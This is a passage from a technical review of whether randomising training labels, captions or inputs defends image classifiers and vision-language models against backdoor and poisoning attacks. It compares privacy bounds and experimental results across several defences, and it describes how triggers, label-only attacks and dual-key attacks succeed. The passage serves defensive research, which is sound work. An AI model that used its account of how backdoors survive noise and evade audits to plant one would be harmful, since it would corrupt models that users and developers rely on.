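$$P_k \le 1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}(1 - P_0).$$

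An attacker who alters four labels therefore cannot be certain of success, but the limit is 99.97%.

Real attacks alter far more than four labels. A defender would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.062 to keep an attack's chance of success below 50% against 100 altered labels. With ten possible labels, this means keeping the true label 10.6% of the time and choosing each other label 9.9% of the time. Few training sets are large enough for a model to learn much from labels this noisy.

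The dataset that defines $P_0$ still contains every triggered image, but with its true label, so the label differential privacy bound doesn't compare the attacked model with one that never encountered the trigger. In the dual-key attack of Walmer and colleagues, for example, a third of the poisoned examples have wrong answers. Only those would count towards $k$, and the rest would stay in both datasets.

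The bound also does not determine how large $P_0$ is. It could be well above 0.1% for a patch like the one Liang and colleagues designed to resemble the target before any poisoning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that a guarantee against backdoors has to cover changes to the training data and the test input together.

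The bound may still cover some poisoned examples that are correctly labelled. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that changing an image until its features no longer match its label is theoretically equivalent to changing the label. On that view, an attacker who makes a picture of a cat look like a dog to the model but keeps the label "cat" has changed one label.

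Actual attacks may achieve much less than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of differentially private learner, neither of which used randomised response, and succeeded only when they could poison enough examples. Their attacks achieved less than the theory permitted, and they could not fully explain the gap. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, call the bound loose. They also describe a dispute over whether the noise protects these models at all, since other settings of the same training methods might explain the effect.

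### Why the most likely label survives

Razmi and colleagues expected label differential privacy to "break the tight association" between a trigger and its target. Noise loosens the association but arguably leaves the important part intact.

Suppose a training set with ten possible labels contains 100 triggered images, all labelled with the target. After randomised response at $\varepsilon = 2$, about 45 of them still have the target label, and each of the other nine labels appears about six times. The target's expected lead of 39 over each other label is more than six times its standard deviation, so a model that learns the most common label for triggered images will almost certainly learn the target.

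This holds at any noise level above $\varepsilon = 0$. If a share $p_j$ of the examples that look like $x$ have label $j$ before the noise, the expected share afterwards is

$$q_j = \frac{1 + (e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,p_j}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}.$$

Since $q_j$ rises with $p_j$, the labels stay in the same order, but the noise shrinks the gaps between them. For ten labels and $\varepsilon = 2$, each gap shrinks to 0.39 times its original size. If 60% of the examples containing a trigger word had the attacker's answer and 40% had one honest answer, the noisy shares would be about 29% and 22%, so the attacker's answer would still be the most common.

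Priebe and colleagues used this ordering to prove that uniform label noise is harmless in the long run for some learners, including some neural networks. These are learners whose estimates of the label probabilities become exact as the data grows. They reach the best possible accuracy as long as the noise changes fewer than $(K-1)/K$ of the labels, or 90% when there are ten classes. Randomised response with any positive $\varepsilon$ stays below this threshold. The theorem applies equally to honest labels and an attacker's, so the learner recovers the pattern in the data before the noise, including the backdoor.

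The loss function offers another way to see this. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* restates a known result about symmetric losses, which add up to the same total over all possible labels whatever the model predicts. Suppose a uniform draw replaces each label with probability $r$. The expected loss of a model $h$ on the noisy data is then

$$(1-r)\,L(h) + \frac{r}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell(h(x), j),$$

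where $L(h)$ is its expected loss on the original data and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. With a symmetric loss the second term is the same for every model, so with unlimited data the best model on the noisy labels is also the best on the original ones. If the original ones contain a backdoor, the best model has it too.

A proof about privacy comes even closer to the case of a trigger. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, imagined a dataset with only two kinds of input, 1 and −1, each with its own label. They randomised $n$ labels and took a majority vote for each kind of input. The expected share of original labels that this recovers is at least

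$$1 - 2\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}-\frac12\right)^{2} n\right].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each label is left unchanged only 52.5% of the time, but about 5,900 examples are enough to recover 95%. If 1 means "patch present" and −1 means "patch absent", the majority vote is a backdoored classifier. Wu and colleagues did not regard this as a failure of label differential privacy, which protects individual labels but does not stop a model from learning general patterns.

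An attacker's wrong labels also do much more harm than the defender's random ones, because they are concentrated on particular inputs. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) found in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that uniform errors do little damage until they reach the same threshold of $(K-1)/K$. Concentrated errors can lower accuracy at far smaller rates, and in tests on synthetic data the worst kind did so with 10% to 20% of labels wrong. Even at a poisoning rate of 1%, nearly all the labels on triggered inputs can be wrong, and adding uniform noise does not reverse that majority.

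### What limited data could change

These results assume plenty of data, but an attacker may have placed only a few examples. A simple learner might give the target output if at least two of three triggered training examples have the target label. An attacker who mislabels all three with the target always succeeds without noise, but succeeds only 43% of the time with ten labels and $\varepsilon = 2$. If the three labels had been correct, random replacements would have produced the target output 1.1% of the time. The attack therefore raises the chance of that output about 40-fold, although the privacy bound would allow a 403-fold increase.

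Noise could harm a backdoor more than ordinary learning. It shrinks every gap between labels by the same factor, but thousands of examples may link red kettles to the answer "red", while only a handful link the patch to "wallet". Sampling error can therefore hide the backdoor while leaving the ordinary pattern visible. The defender's advantage shrinks as the attacker adds examples. Carlini and Terzis poisoned only 300 of 3 million images, but if 45% of their false captions had survived, 135 would still have pointed to the target.

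The training method also matters. Priebe and colleagues note that AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, can withstand massive uniform noise if training stops at the right time and the starting classifiers are rich enough, but is otherwise highly susceptible to it. They also describe earlier work on neural networks in which correctly labelled examples dominate early in training and wrongly labelled ones dominate later. A defender might therefore hope to stop training before the model learns a trigger that noise has weakened. This is less likely to work if the trigger is conspicuous and easy to learn, as a rare word in a question often is.

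Even a model that has learned the backdoor may give the target label a lower probability. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies, an ideal learner would give the target a probability of 45% on triggered inputs. A classifier that always picks its most likely label would still choose the target every time. A system that samples its answer from the model's probabilities would choose the target only 45% of the time, but it would also answer ordinary inputs correctly only 45% of the time. Experiments with noisy labels are needed to show how much of this applies to real networks, and training with noisy labels also requires more data.

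### What is there to randomise in a multimodal model?

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed list of labels. No known study has tested strict randomised response against an image-text backdoor, so we can only reason about how well the rule would suit multimodal models.

Randomised response fits fusion models best because they choose from a list of answers, but a long list makes it difficult to use. With 3,000 possible answers, $\varepsilon = 2$ would preserve only about one correct answer in 400. Preserving 45% of them requires $\varepsilon = 7.8$, and a single altered label then raises the bound from a 0.1% baseline to above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

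Ghazi and colleagues offer a way around this. Their method, RRWithPrior, starts from a rough guess at the probability of each label, which must not depend on the label that the defender is about to randomise. It takes the $k$ most probable labels and applies randomised response to that shortlist. If the recorded label isn't on the shortlist, the method replaces it with a random one that is. It chooses the $k$ that maximises the expected chance of keeping the true label,

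$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}\times(\text{total probability of the top } k \text{ labels}).$$

Suppose the guess for "What colour is the kettle?" is 60% "red", 30% "orange" and 5% "brown". At $\varepsilon = 2$ the formula gives 0.60 for a shortlist of one, 0.79 for two and 0.75 for three, so the method shortlists "red" and "orange".

Ghazi and colleagues designed the shortlist to preserve accuracy, but it could also remove poison. The attacker's answer "wallet" is not on the shortlist for a question about colour, so it would always be replaced, whereas ordinary randomised response would sometimes keep it. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a plausible target such as "orange". The shortlist must also come from a trustworthy source. In the multi-stage version of the method, a model trained on one part of the data supplies the shortlists for the next part. If that model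 has already learned the backdoor, it may put "wallet" on the shortlist for every triggered image.

In contrastive models, the defender would randomise the pairing of images and captions, most simply by replacing some captions with others from the same dataset. This does not satisfy label differential privacy, because the proof requires a list of alternatives that stays the same when one label changes. Here the list is made up of the dataset's own captions, so an attacker who adds a new caption also changes the list. Even with a fixed list of 3 million captions, keeping 45% of the pairs would require $\varepsilon$ of about 14.7, and one altered caption could then raise the attacker's chances by a factor of up to 2.5 million. Swapping captions at random may still disrupt an attack, but it provides no useful guarantee.

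A generative model's labels are free-text answers, which have too many alternatives to list, except when the answer is a number. *RPWithPrior* (2026) extends label differential privacy to numeric labels by estimating a suitable interval and drawing random replacements from it. A defender could do something similar for questions such as "How many people are in the picture?", whose answers fall within a sensible range.

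For other answers, the defender could randomise individual tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the defender keeps each token of an answer with probability 90% and otherwise replaces it with a random one. This needs $\varepsilon$ of about 13 per token, or 130 for a ten-token answer, and the guarantee covers only changes between answers of the same length. Only 35% of ten-token answers would remain unchanged. The attacker's phrase would be altered at the same rate, but the original token would still be far more common than any other at each position, so a model with enough poisoned examples could learn the phrase.

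## Has randomising training labels worked against backdoors?

Randomising labels has weakened backdoors in small image classifiers, and has sometimes almost eliminated them. In the most direct test, Razmi and colleagues compared two methods that add noise to labels with two that work differently.

### Four methods against one patch

They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each dataset they picked two classes at random, pasted a 4×4 patch into the corner of half the training images from the first class, and relabelled those images as the second. This poisoned 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, or 5% of the training set. With no defence, the CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 91.24% and an attack success rate of 98.1%. On MNIST the figures were 98.92% and 100%.

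LP-2ST is the two-stage version of Ghazi and colleagues' shortlist method, so it is a strict form of randomised response. It trains a model on randomised labels from the first part of the data, then uses that model to produce the shortlists for the second part.

ALIBI randomises labels more loosely. It writes each label as ten numbers, with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to each number, so most changes are small and a few are large. During training, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original label from the noisy numbers.

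**DP-SGD** leaves the labels alone and changes how the model learns from them. Each training example has a gradient $g_i$, the direction and size of the change to the weights that its error calls for. DP-SGD shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$, which is called clipping, and then adds Gaussian noise. For a batch of $B$ examples, the update follows

$$\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right].$$

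**PATE** trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data. The teachers vote on labels for another set of images, the defender adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. The defender can also discard images on which too few teachers agree.

Against the 5% attack on CIFAR-10, LP-2ST at $\varepsilon = 1$ reduced the attack success rate to 39%, with a clean accuracy of 78%. DP-SGD did best at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With ALIBI, accuracy and attack success fell roughly in proportion. PATE without noise did better than all of them.

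Razmi and colleagues then weakened the attack, poisoning only 10% of the first class (1% of the training set). For each method, they looked for the largest $\varepsilon$ (the least noise) that kept the attack success rate at or below 1%.

| Method | Where the noise goes | Largest $\varepsilon$ that stopped the attack | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | Labels | 2 | 89.53% | 59 s |
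| DP-SGD | Gradients | 2 | 88.67% | 140 s |
| PATE | Vote counts | No noise needed | 85.02% | 220 s |
| LP-2ST | Labels | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 s |

The methods can be compared on accuracy but not directly on $\varepsilon$, because the two label methods protect only an example's label, while DP-SGD and PATE protect the whole example. ALIBI stopped the weaker attack and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, while LP-2ST lost more than eleven.

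The experiments tested the defence under favourable conditions. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained only the final layers of a network whose image features came from another dataset, so the poisoned labels could not alter those features. The attack used one conspicuous patch on images from one class. Results on MNIST, where they trained the whole network from scratch, showed similar trends, but MNIST is a very easy dataset.

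### Why the two label methods differ

ALIBI did better with few poisoned examples, and LP-2ST did better with many poisoned examples and strong noise. Razmi and colleagues suggest that ALIBI's accuracy and attack success fall together because ALIBI randomises every label once, at the start. This can't be the whole explanation, since LP-2ST also draws each label's noise only once.

The number of examples behind each pattern probably matters more. The weaker attack has 500 patched images against 4,500 ordinary images of the same class, so mild noise can be enough to hide the attacker's labels, and ALIBI then has the advantage of preserving more of the ordinary labels' information. The stronger attack has 2,500 of each, so noise heavy enough to hide the attacker's labels also hides the ordinary ones.

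LP-2ST can go further, because its shortlist can overrule the attacker's label. Suppose the attacker has patched a picture of a truck and labelled it "deer", and the first-stage model gives "truck" a score of 2.0, "deer" 1.8 and everything else almost nothing. The method turns scores $z_i$ into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the top class dominates. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 55% and 45%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the rule for choosing a shortlist gives 0.55 for one label and 0.73 for two, so both go on the list and "deer" survives 73% of the time. At $T = 0.1$, the setting Razmi and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, the probabilities become 88% and 12%. The rule now prefers a shortlist of one, and the label becomes "truck" whatever the attacker wrote.

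The researchers found that a lower temperature reduced attack success, and they proposed a similar explanation. In this example, the protection comes from relabelling, and the second stage has no randomness left. If the first-stage model had already learned the trigger, relabelling would give every image containing it the attacker's label.

The shortlist may not account for all of the effect. Razmi and colleagues also varied the share of data in the first stage up to 100%, which is plain randomised response with no shortlist, and found no clear relation between that share and attack success. With plain randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$, the target would still be the most common label on patched images, with about 580 of 2,500 labels against 210 for each alternative, but a network trained for a limited time may not learn that difference. Without noise, the models fitted patched images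 faster than clean ones early in training. At $\varepsilon = 1$, they fitted clean images faster under both LP-2ST and ALIBI, although the gap was small for ALIBI.

### Is the noise responsible?

PATE's success without noise suggests that other parts of these methods can stop a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 40,000 images were divided among 200 teachers, so each learned from about 200. Even in the stronger attack, only around ten of those had the patch. The student used an image only if the leading label had more than 180 votes. Teachers that had learned the patch would disagree with those that hadn't about the label of a patched image, and the threshold would remove it.

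Researchers disagree about whether DP-SGD's protection comes from clipping or noise. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. Clipping limits a gradient's size and noise perturbs its direction, so they tested the two separately. Against random label errors, clipping alone reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise made the accuracy loss worse.

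They also tested targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. In a simple model trained on shopping records, clipping gradients reduced the success rate of a single poisoned example from 46.58% to 9.33%. An attacker who could add several examples still succeeded over 94% of the time, but needed 5.43 of them on average instead of 1.08. Clipping each gradient is not enough because small gradients that point the same way add up. Adding strong noise reduced the attack's success rate to 7.14%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

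Razmi and colleagues describe the results of this work on backdoors as not promising, whereas the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes DP-SGD as a successful defence against poisoning. Hong and colleagues did not measure whether DP-SGD stops a backdoor. They used images with a white square only to study gradients, and found that the gradients differed greatly from clean ones at first, but less as the model learned the square. This suggests that clipping can reduce the difference most early in training. Razmi and colleagues also found that DP-SGD resisted the patch in the early epochs (passes over the data), and proposed stopping training early.

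Jagielski and Oprea (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that differential privacy itself is not a defence. They trained a simple classifier to tell two handwritten digits apart, using a private method that adds noise but doesn't clip gradients. The attacker inserted five mislabelled copies of one test image, again with no trigger. If $L$ is the model's loss on that image, their measure of vulnerability is

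$$V = \frac{L_{\text{private, poisoned}} - L_{\text{ordinary, clean}}}{L_{\text{ordinary, poisoned}} - L_{\text{ordinary, clean}}}.$$

A perfect defence scores 0 and an undefended model scores 1. The private models' median score was 9.23 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 27.28 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so more noise made them more vulnerable by this measure.

However, $V$ combines harm from the poison with harm from the noise. Suppose poisoning raises an ordinary model's loss from 0.1 to 0.3, and a private model's loss is 0.9 with or without the poison. Then $V = 4$, although the poison had no effect on the private model. A high $V$ is a fair warning about accuracy, but it doesn't show that noise fails to hide a trigger. A backdoor attack succeeds only if the model gives the attacker's target output, and with ten classes most random errors would give a different one.

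Jagielski and Oprea credit clipping instead, but their evidence is thin. They tested only 20 target images, and clipping without noise gave a score below 1 in 45% to 60% of cases, depending on the clipping limit. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) partly supports them. It reports that many poisoning attacks do much worse under clipping, though an attacker can design one to withstand it. Jagielski and Oprea also accept that neural networks may behave differently from their simple classifier.

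The clearest comparison of clipping and noise on actual backdoors is in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their changes to the model. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) added noise to gradients or to participants' updates, not to labels. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a single attacker took part in every round and used one white pixel as the trigger.

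| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping, limit 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping, limit 5, with a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping, limit 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Clipping and noise by the server, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |
| Clipping and noise by the server, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |
| Clipping and noise by each participant, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
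| Clipping and noise by each participant, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10% | 62% |

With a clipping limit of 5, noise more than halved the attack success rate with almost no loss of accuracy. But tighter clipping without noise worked better, and nearly matched the strongest private method while keeping about 12 more points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where the backdoor made the model label red cars as cats, the success rate was 26% with clipping alone and 14% with a little noise added. On tweets, server noise at $\varepsilon = 2.2$ lowered the success rate from 95% to about 15%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, little better than guessing whether a tweet is positive or negative.

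It also matters who adds the noise. When honest participants added it and attackers did not, the backdoor became more effective. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) likewise found success rates near 100% for attackers who skipped the noise, if the server had no other defence. Attackers who added it succeeded much less often, though the noise might help hide their updates from detection. A defender should therefore randomise labels after collecting them, rather than rely on annotators to do it.

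Clipping may explain much of DP-SGD's success, but not the results for LP-2ST and ALIBI, which do not use it. Those results remain the best evidence that changing labels at random can weaken a backdoor, although relabelling and incomplete training may also have contributed.

### When the attacker changes only labels

Some backdoors require no altered training images. The FLIP attack first trains models on a copy of the dataset with an ordinary backdoor and records how their weights change. It then searches for labels that would make the weights of a model trained on the clean images change in the same way, and keeps the most effective label changes. A model trained with these labels receives no image containing the trigger until it is in use.

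Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the FLIP attack on CIFAR-10. Changing 1,500 of 50,000 labels (3%) made the model classify 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer, and clean accuracy fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. The relabelled images included classes other than trucks, and some were given false labels other than "deer".

Researchers tested ways to find and delete the false labels, which they call auditing. One audit checks whether an image's label agrees with those of the 20 most similar images. In an attack that labelled dogs as cats, measuring similarity with the poisoned model's features gave an AUC of 0.546, close to guessing. Features from DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on these labels, gave 0.967. Features from a model trained on the correct labels gave 0.995, which suggests that the poisoned model's features were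 poor because training had fitted them to the false labels.

A second audit compares each image with the average features of every class. On the truck attack, it deleted 2,981 images, and a model retrained on the rest had an attack success rate of 0.2% and a clean accuracy of 92.23%. SPECTRE, an earlier defence that uses the poisoned model's features, deleted 10,000 images and reached a success rate of 0.97% and a clean accuracy of 90.94%. On the dog attack, the second audit lowered the success rate from 94.67% to only 24.3%, compared with a floor of 6.1% for a model trained on correct labels.

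Better detection did not always give a safer model. On the dog attack, a standard method for finding label errors had a slightly higher AUC than the second audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when both deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time with the standard method, compared with 25.7% with the second audit. An attacker who knew about the second audit could choose labels so that it found only 1.4% of them. DINOv2 already distinguishes CIFAR-10's classes well, so the audits may do worse on unfamiliar material such as medical scans.

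Dey and Islam deleted suspicious labels and did not randomise any. This attack suits label differential privacy unusually well because the training images contain no trigger. Restoring the 1,500 labels therefore gives a completely clean dataset, and the privacy bound compares the attacked model with an unpoisoned one. But the bound is useless with this many altered labels. The clean model calls 0.1% of triggered trucks deer, and to guarantee that the attack keeps this rate below 50% would require $\varepsilon$ of about 0.004, which would make the labels almost pure noise.

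Milder noise might still work in practice. At $\varepsilon = 2$, plain randomised response would keep about 680 of the attacker's 1,500 labels and add some 27,000 random errors, which could divert training from the trajectory that FLIP's labels were chosen to produce. Nobody appears to have tested this. The audits also suggest that LP-2ST's shortlists would be safer if they were built from a public model's features, which the attacker's labels cannot have influenced. The shortlists would still depend on other labels in the dataset, some of which are false.

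### No direct test on image-text models

As of December 2026, no known study has applied randomised response to the labels, captions or answers of an image-text model and measured the effect on a backdoor. The nearest work aims to protect the training data or the people behind it rather than defend against backdoors. *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI* (2023) trains CLIP with differential privacy, and *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (2024) does the same for a captioning model.

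The CIFAR-10 results are a weak guide to how randomisation would work in multimodal models. The experiments used ten fixed classes, and the attacker gave every patched image a false label. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that backdoors in models such as CLIP often exploit shortcuts in the embeddings, which makes them hard to detect from labels or predictions. Randomising captions might avoid that difficulty because it doesn't require detection, but it would also disturb the correct image-caption pairs from which the model learns.

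In any such test, randomised labels would have a strong competitor in *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which repairs a backdoored CLIP model after training. It searches for changes to clean images that move their embeddings as far as possible, then trains the model to bring those embeddings back. On two versions of CLIP, this reduced the success rate of all six image attacks tested to below 1%, with competitive clean accuracy. It requires no random labels and no knowledge of the trigger or target.

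## What happens when training images, captions and answers are perturbed?

Perturbing the training data has greatly reduced some backdoors in image-text models, but none of the methods used is strictly randomised response. Each changes the images, captions or answers partly at random and partly by a rule. The privacy bound does not cover them, so the evidence for them is experimental.

Strict randomised response works poorly for captions and written answers because a random replacement is almost always wrong. With ten classes, a label drawn uniformly has a 10% chance of being correct. If one caption in 1,000 mentions a kettle, a caption drawn uniformly for a photograph of a kettle has only a 0.1% chance of mentioning one. Researchers have tried both choosing replacements that suit the image and leaving the caption or answer unchanged while perturbing the inputs that go with it.

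### Captions from a random pool

The oldest of these methods is RoCLIP, a way of training contrastive models from scratch. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, keep a pool of captions equal to 2% of the dataset. In every third pass over the data, they ignore each image's own caption and train the image to match the pool caption with the closest embedding. If $u_i$ is the image's embedding and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of caption embeddings in the pool, the replacement is

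$$v_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{P}} \lVert u_i - v \rVert_2.$$

After each batch, the method adds that batch's captions to the pool and removes the oldest ones. In the other passes, images keep their own captions. Throughout training, the method also crops, flips, recolours and blurs images at random, and deletes words, swaps them or replaces them with synonyms.

The captions in the pool are chosen at random, as are the changes to each image and caption. However, a rule determines each replacement caption, whereas randomised response would draw it at random, regardless of the image. Training also still uses the attacker's image-caption pairs in two of every three passes through the data, or 16 of the 24 passes in the main experiment.

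The rule relies on the model learning clean pairs faster than poisoned ones. Many clean pairs link pictures of cats to captions about cats, so the model places these close together early in training. Few other examples support pairing a patched picture of a cat with a caption about basketball. The picture's nearest caption in the pool will therefore probably be about cats, which breaks the attacker's pairing. The pool can contain some of the attacker's captions, but they do harm only if they are closer to the image than every clean caption.

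In the main experiment, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman trained CLIP on one million image-caption pairs and added 150 poisoned pairs (about 0.015%). The trigger was a small patch in the top left corner of the image. RoCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 78% to 0% on 300 test images. In smaller experiments with 100,000 pairs, it reduced the success rate from 28% to 0.33% for a faint blended pattern, from 43.4% to 0.67% for a slight warping of the image, and from 97.3% to 0% for an attack with correctly labelled images. Those three tests poisoned between 0.09% and 0.512% of the data. The researchers also report good results with 1% of the data poisoned, but that test targeted particular images and did not use a trigger.

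The effect on clean accuracy depends on the classification method. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.2% to 24.1% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they classified images by comparing them with written descriptions, accuracy fell from 34.9% to 30.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.6% to 6.6% on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop means almost a third fewer correct answers, although the researchers call performance with this method similar to CLIP's.

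The pool is also probably not needed to stop a backdoor. The researchers tested the two parts of RoCLIP separately on 100,000 pairs, 90 of which had the patch.

| Training method | Attack success rate, patch | Success of targeted poisoning | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.3% | 75% | 62.1% |
| Random changes to images and captions | 0.33% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
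| Caption pool | 0.67% | 0% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Random changes alone almost eliminated the backdoor and gave the best accuracy. The pool mattered more against targeted poisoning, where the attacker pairs one picture with many false captions.

The pool probably lowers accuracy because it has no good caption for some images. For example, a pool of 20,000 captions has only an 18% chance of containing one about a subject that appears once in 100,000 captions. A larger pool should help, and in the smaller experiments accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.5% to 67.9% as the pool grew from 0.2% to 20% of the data. The defence stopped the patch at every pool size.

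The RoCLIP experiments only used triggers in the image, so they don't show how the defence handles a trigger word or a dual-key trigger. An attacker might also pick a target that resembles the original image, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, so that the nearest caption suits the attack. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tried 15 poisoned pairs from similar categories and report that the defence still worked. The test was small and didn't include an attacker who knows how the pool works and optimises a patch to match it.

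### Changing the image and the instruction

A generative model has no pool of matching captions to draw on, because each answer belongs to a particular question. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustIT, which leaves the answers unchanged and perturbs both inputs during fine-tuning. It is designed for models in which the image encoder and most of the language model stay fixed. Training changes only the adapter between them and the layers that convert words to and from numbers.

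For each example, the method makes a second version of the image by flipping it or changing its colours slightly, and a second version of the instruction by dropping words or substituting synonyms. It then adds a penalty when the two versions produce different internal representations:

$$\lVert H(x) - H(A_v(x))\rVert^2 + \lVert E(q) - E(A_t(q))\rVert^2.$$

Here $H$ is the adapter, $E$ is the part that represents words, and $A_v$ and $A_t$ are the random changes to the image and the text. The usual training loss still uses the original example with its recorded answer, so the attacker's answer always remains, whereas randomised response might remove it.

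In the question "Consider what colour is the kettle?", the first word is the trigger. If random dropout removes "consider", the penalty pushes the model to represent the question the same way with and without it. The word then carries less information that could activate the backdoor.

The argument is weaker for a patch, since a flip or a change of colour doesn't remove it. The penalty could teach the model to recognise the patch in more colours and positions. Xun and colleagues argue that backdoors depend on an exact pattern and that slight changes disrupt them. This may be true of the triggers they tested, but a backdoor trained on varied triggers might be less fragile.

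The other half of RobustIT is a rule. It computes how strongly each channel of the adapter (one of the numbers in its representation of an image) responds on average, and updates a running average after each batch:

$$s_d \leftarrow \beta s_d + (1-\beta)a_d,$$

where $a_d$ is the average size of channel $d$'s response in the latest batch and $\beta$ sets how slowly the running average changes. The method switches off the half of the channels with the highest running averages, on the theory that a trigger produces unusually strong responses.

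Xun and colleagues fine-tuned Otter, a small open vision-language model, on 2.8 million examples, 1% of them poisoned. They measured seven attacks on two sets of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO. On Flickr30k, RobustIT reduced the success rate of a blended-pattern attack from 90.6% to 0.8%. It reduced the success rate of VL-Trojan, which uses optimised triggers in image and text, from 97.2% to 3.4%. The success rates of the other five attacks fell to 0.1% or less. One of these, a corner patch, had succeeded only 13.9% of the time without a defence, so its fall to 0% is less impressive.

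RobustIT raised the CIDEr score on Flickr30k from 36.1 to 54.1 when the training data was unpoisoned. When the data was poisoned, models defended with RobustIT scored between 35.4 and 41.3, usually only a few points above undefended models trained on the same data.

The researchers tested the random changes and the rule separately against VL-Trojan on COCO. The undefended model in this test had an attack success rate of 81.92% and a CIDEr score of 69.2.

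| Defence | Attack success rate | CIDEr | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.92% | 69.2 | 1,206 s |
| Switching off channels | 7.96% | 74.8 | 1,203 s |
| Random changes with the consistency penalty | 3.28% | 67.1 | 1,359 s |
| Both | 0.58% | 74.4 | 1,373 s |

Random changes did more against the backdoor, while switching off channels improved the captions. It is less clear whether the rule works by finding suspicious channels. At $\beta = 1$ the running average stays at its starting value, so the rule cannot respond to the trigger, yet the attack success rate was 7.96%, close to the 6.98% at $\beta = 0.9$. Training with half the channels missing may therefore account for much of the benefit. At $\beta = 0$, where the rule uses only the latest batch, the attack success rate fell to 1.10%, but the CIDEr score also fell, to 61.0.

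### Penalising answers that never change

RobustIT rewards a model for stability when its inputs change, but Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, treat too much stability as a sign of a backdoor. They expect the wording of a normal answer to vary a little, whereas a model with a backdoor tends to give the same response whatever else is in the picture.

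For each training example, their method covers, shuffles or fills with noise a random block of the image. The block takes up between 1% and 5% of the area and can be anywhere. The question and the recorded answer stay the same. The model processes both versions, and the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \lVert \phi - \tilde\phi \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\,\text{sim}(p, \tilde p) + \lambda_3 \max(0, H_0 - H(p)),$$

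averaged over the examples and the tokens in their answers. The first added term keeps the model's internal features, $\phi$ and $\tilde\phi$, similar for the two images. The second penalises similar probabilities for the next token, $p$ and $\tilde p$. The last discourages overconfidence by penalising a distribution whose entropy $H(p)$, a measure of how spread out it is, falls below a floor $H_0$. Only the block is random; the penalties are fixed rules.

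Similarity here is the cosine between the two lists of probabilities. For example, with only two possible tokens, if a backdoored model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1% for the original image and 98% and 2% for the altered one, the similarity is almost exactly 1. If a clean model's probabilities change from 70% and 30% to 40% and 60%, the similarity is about 0.84, so the penalty is smaller.

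Fang and colleagues argue that backdoored examples therefore receive an unusually large gradient, but this is wrong in the extreme case. When the two distributions are identical, the penalty is at its largest but its gradient is zero, because cosine similarity is flat at its maximum. The penalty can push the distributions apart only after something else has made them differ. It also applies to correct answers that should stay the same, such as the colour of a red kettle when part of the table is covered.

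The method nevertheless weakened every attack tested. In each test, 5% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and an attack counted as successful if the output contained the word "banana". The success rates below are for OpenFlamingo, tested with COCO photographs.

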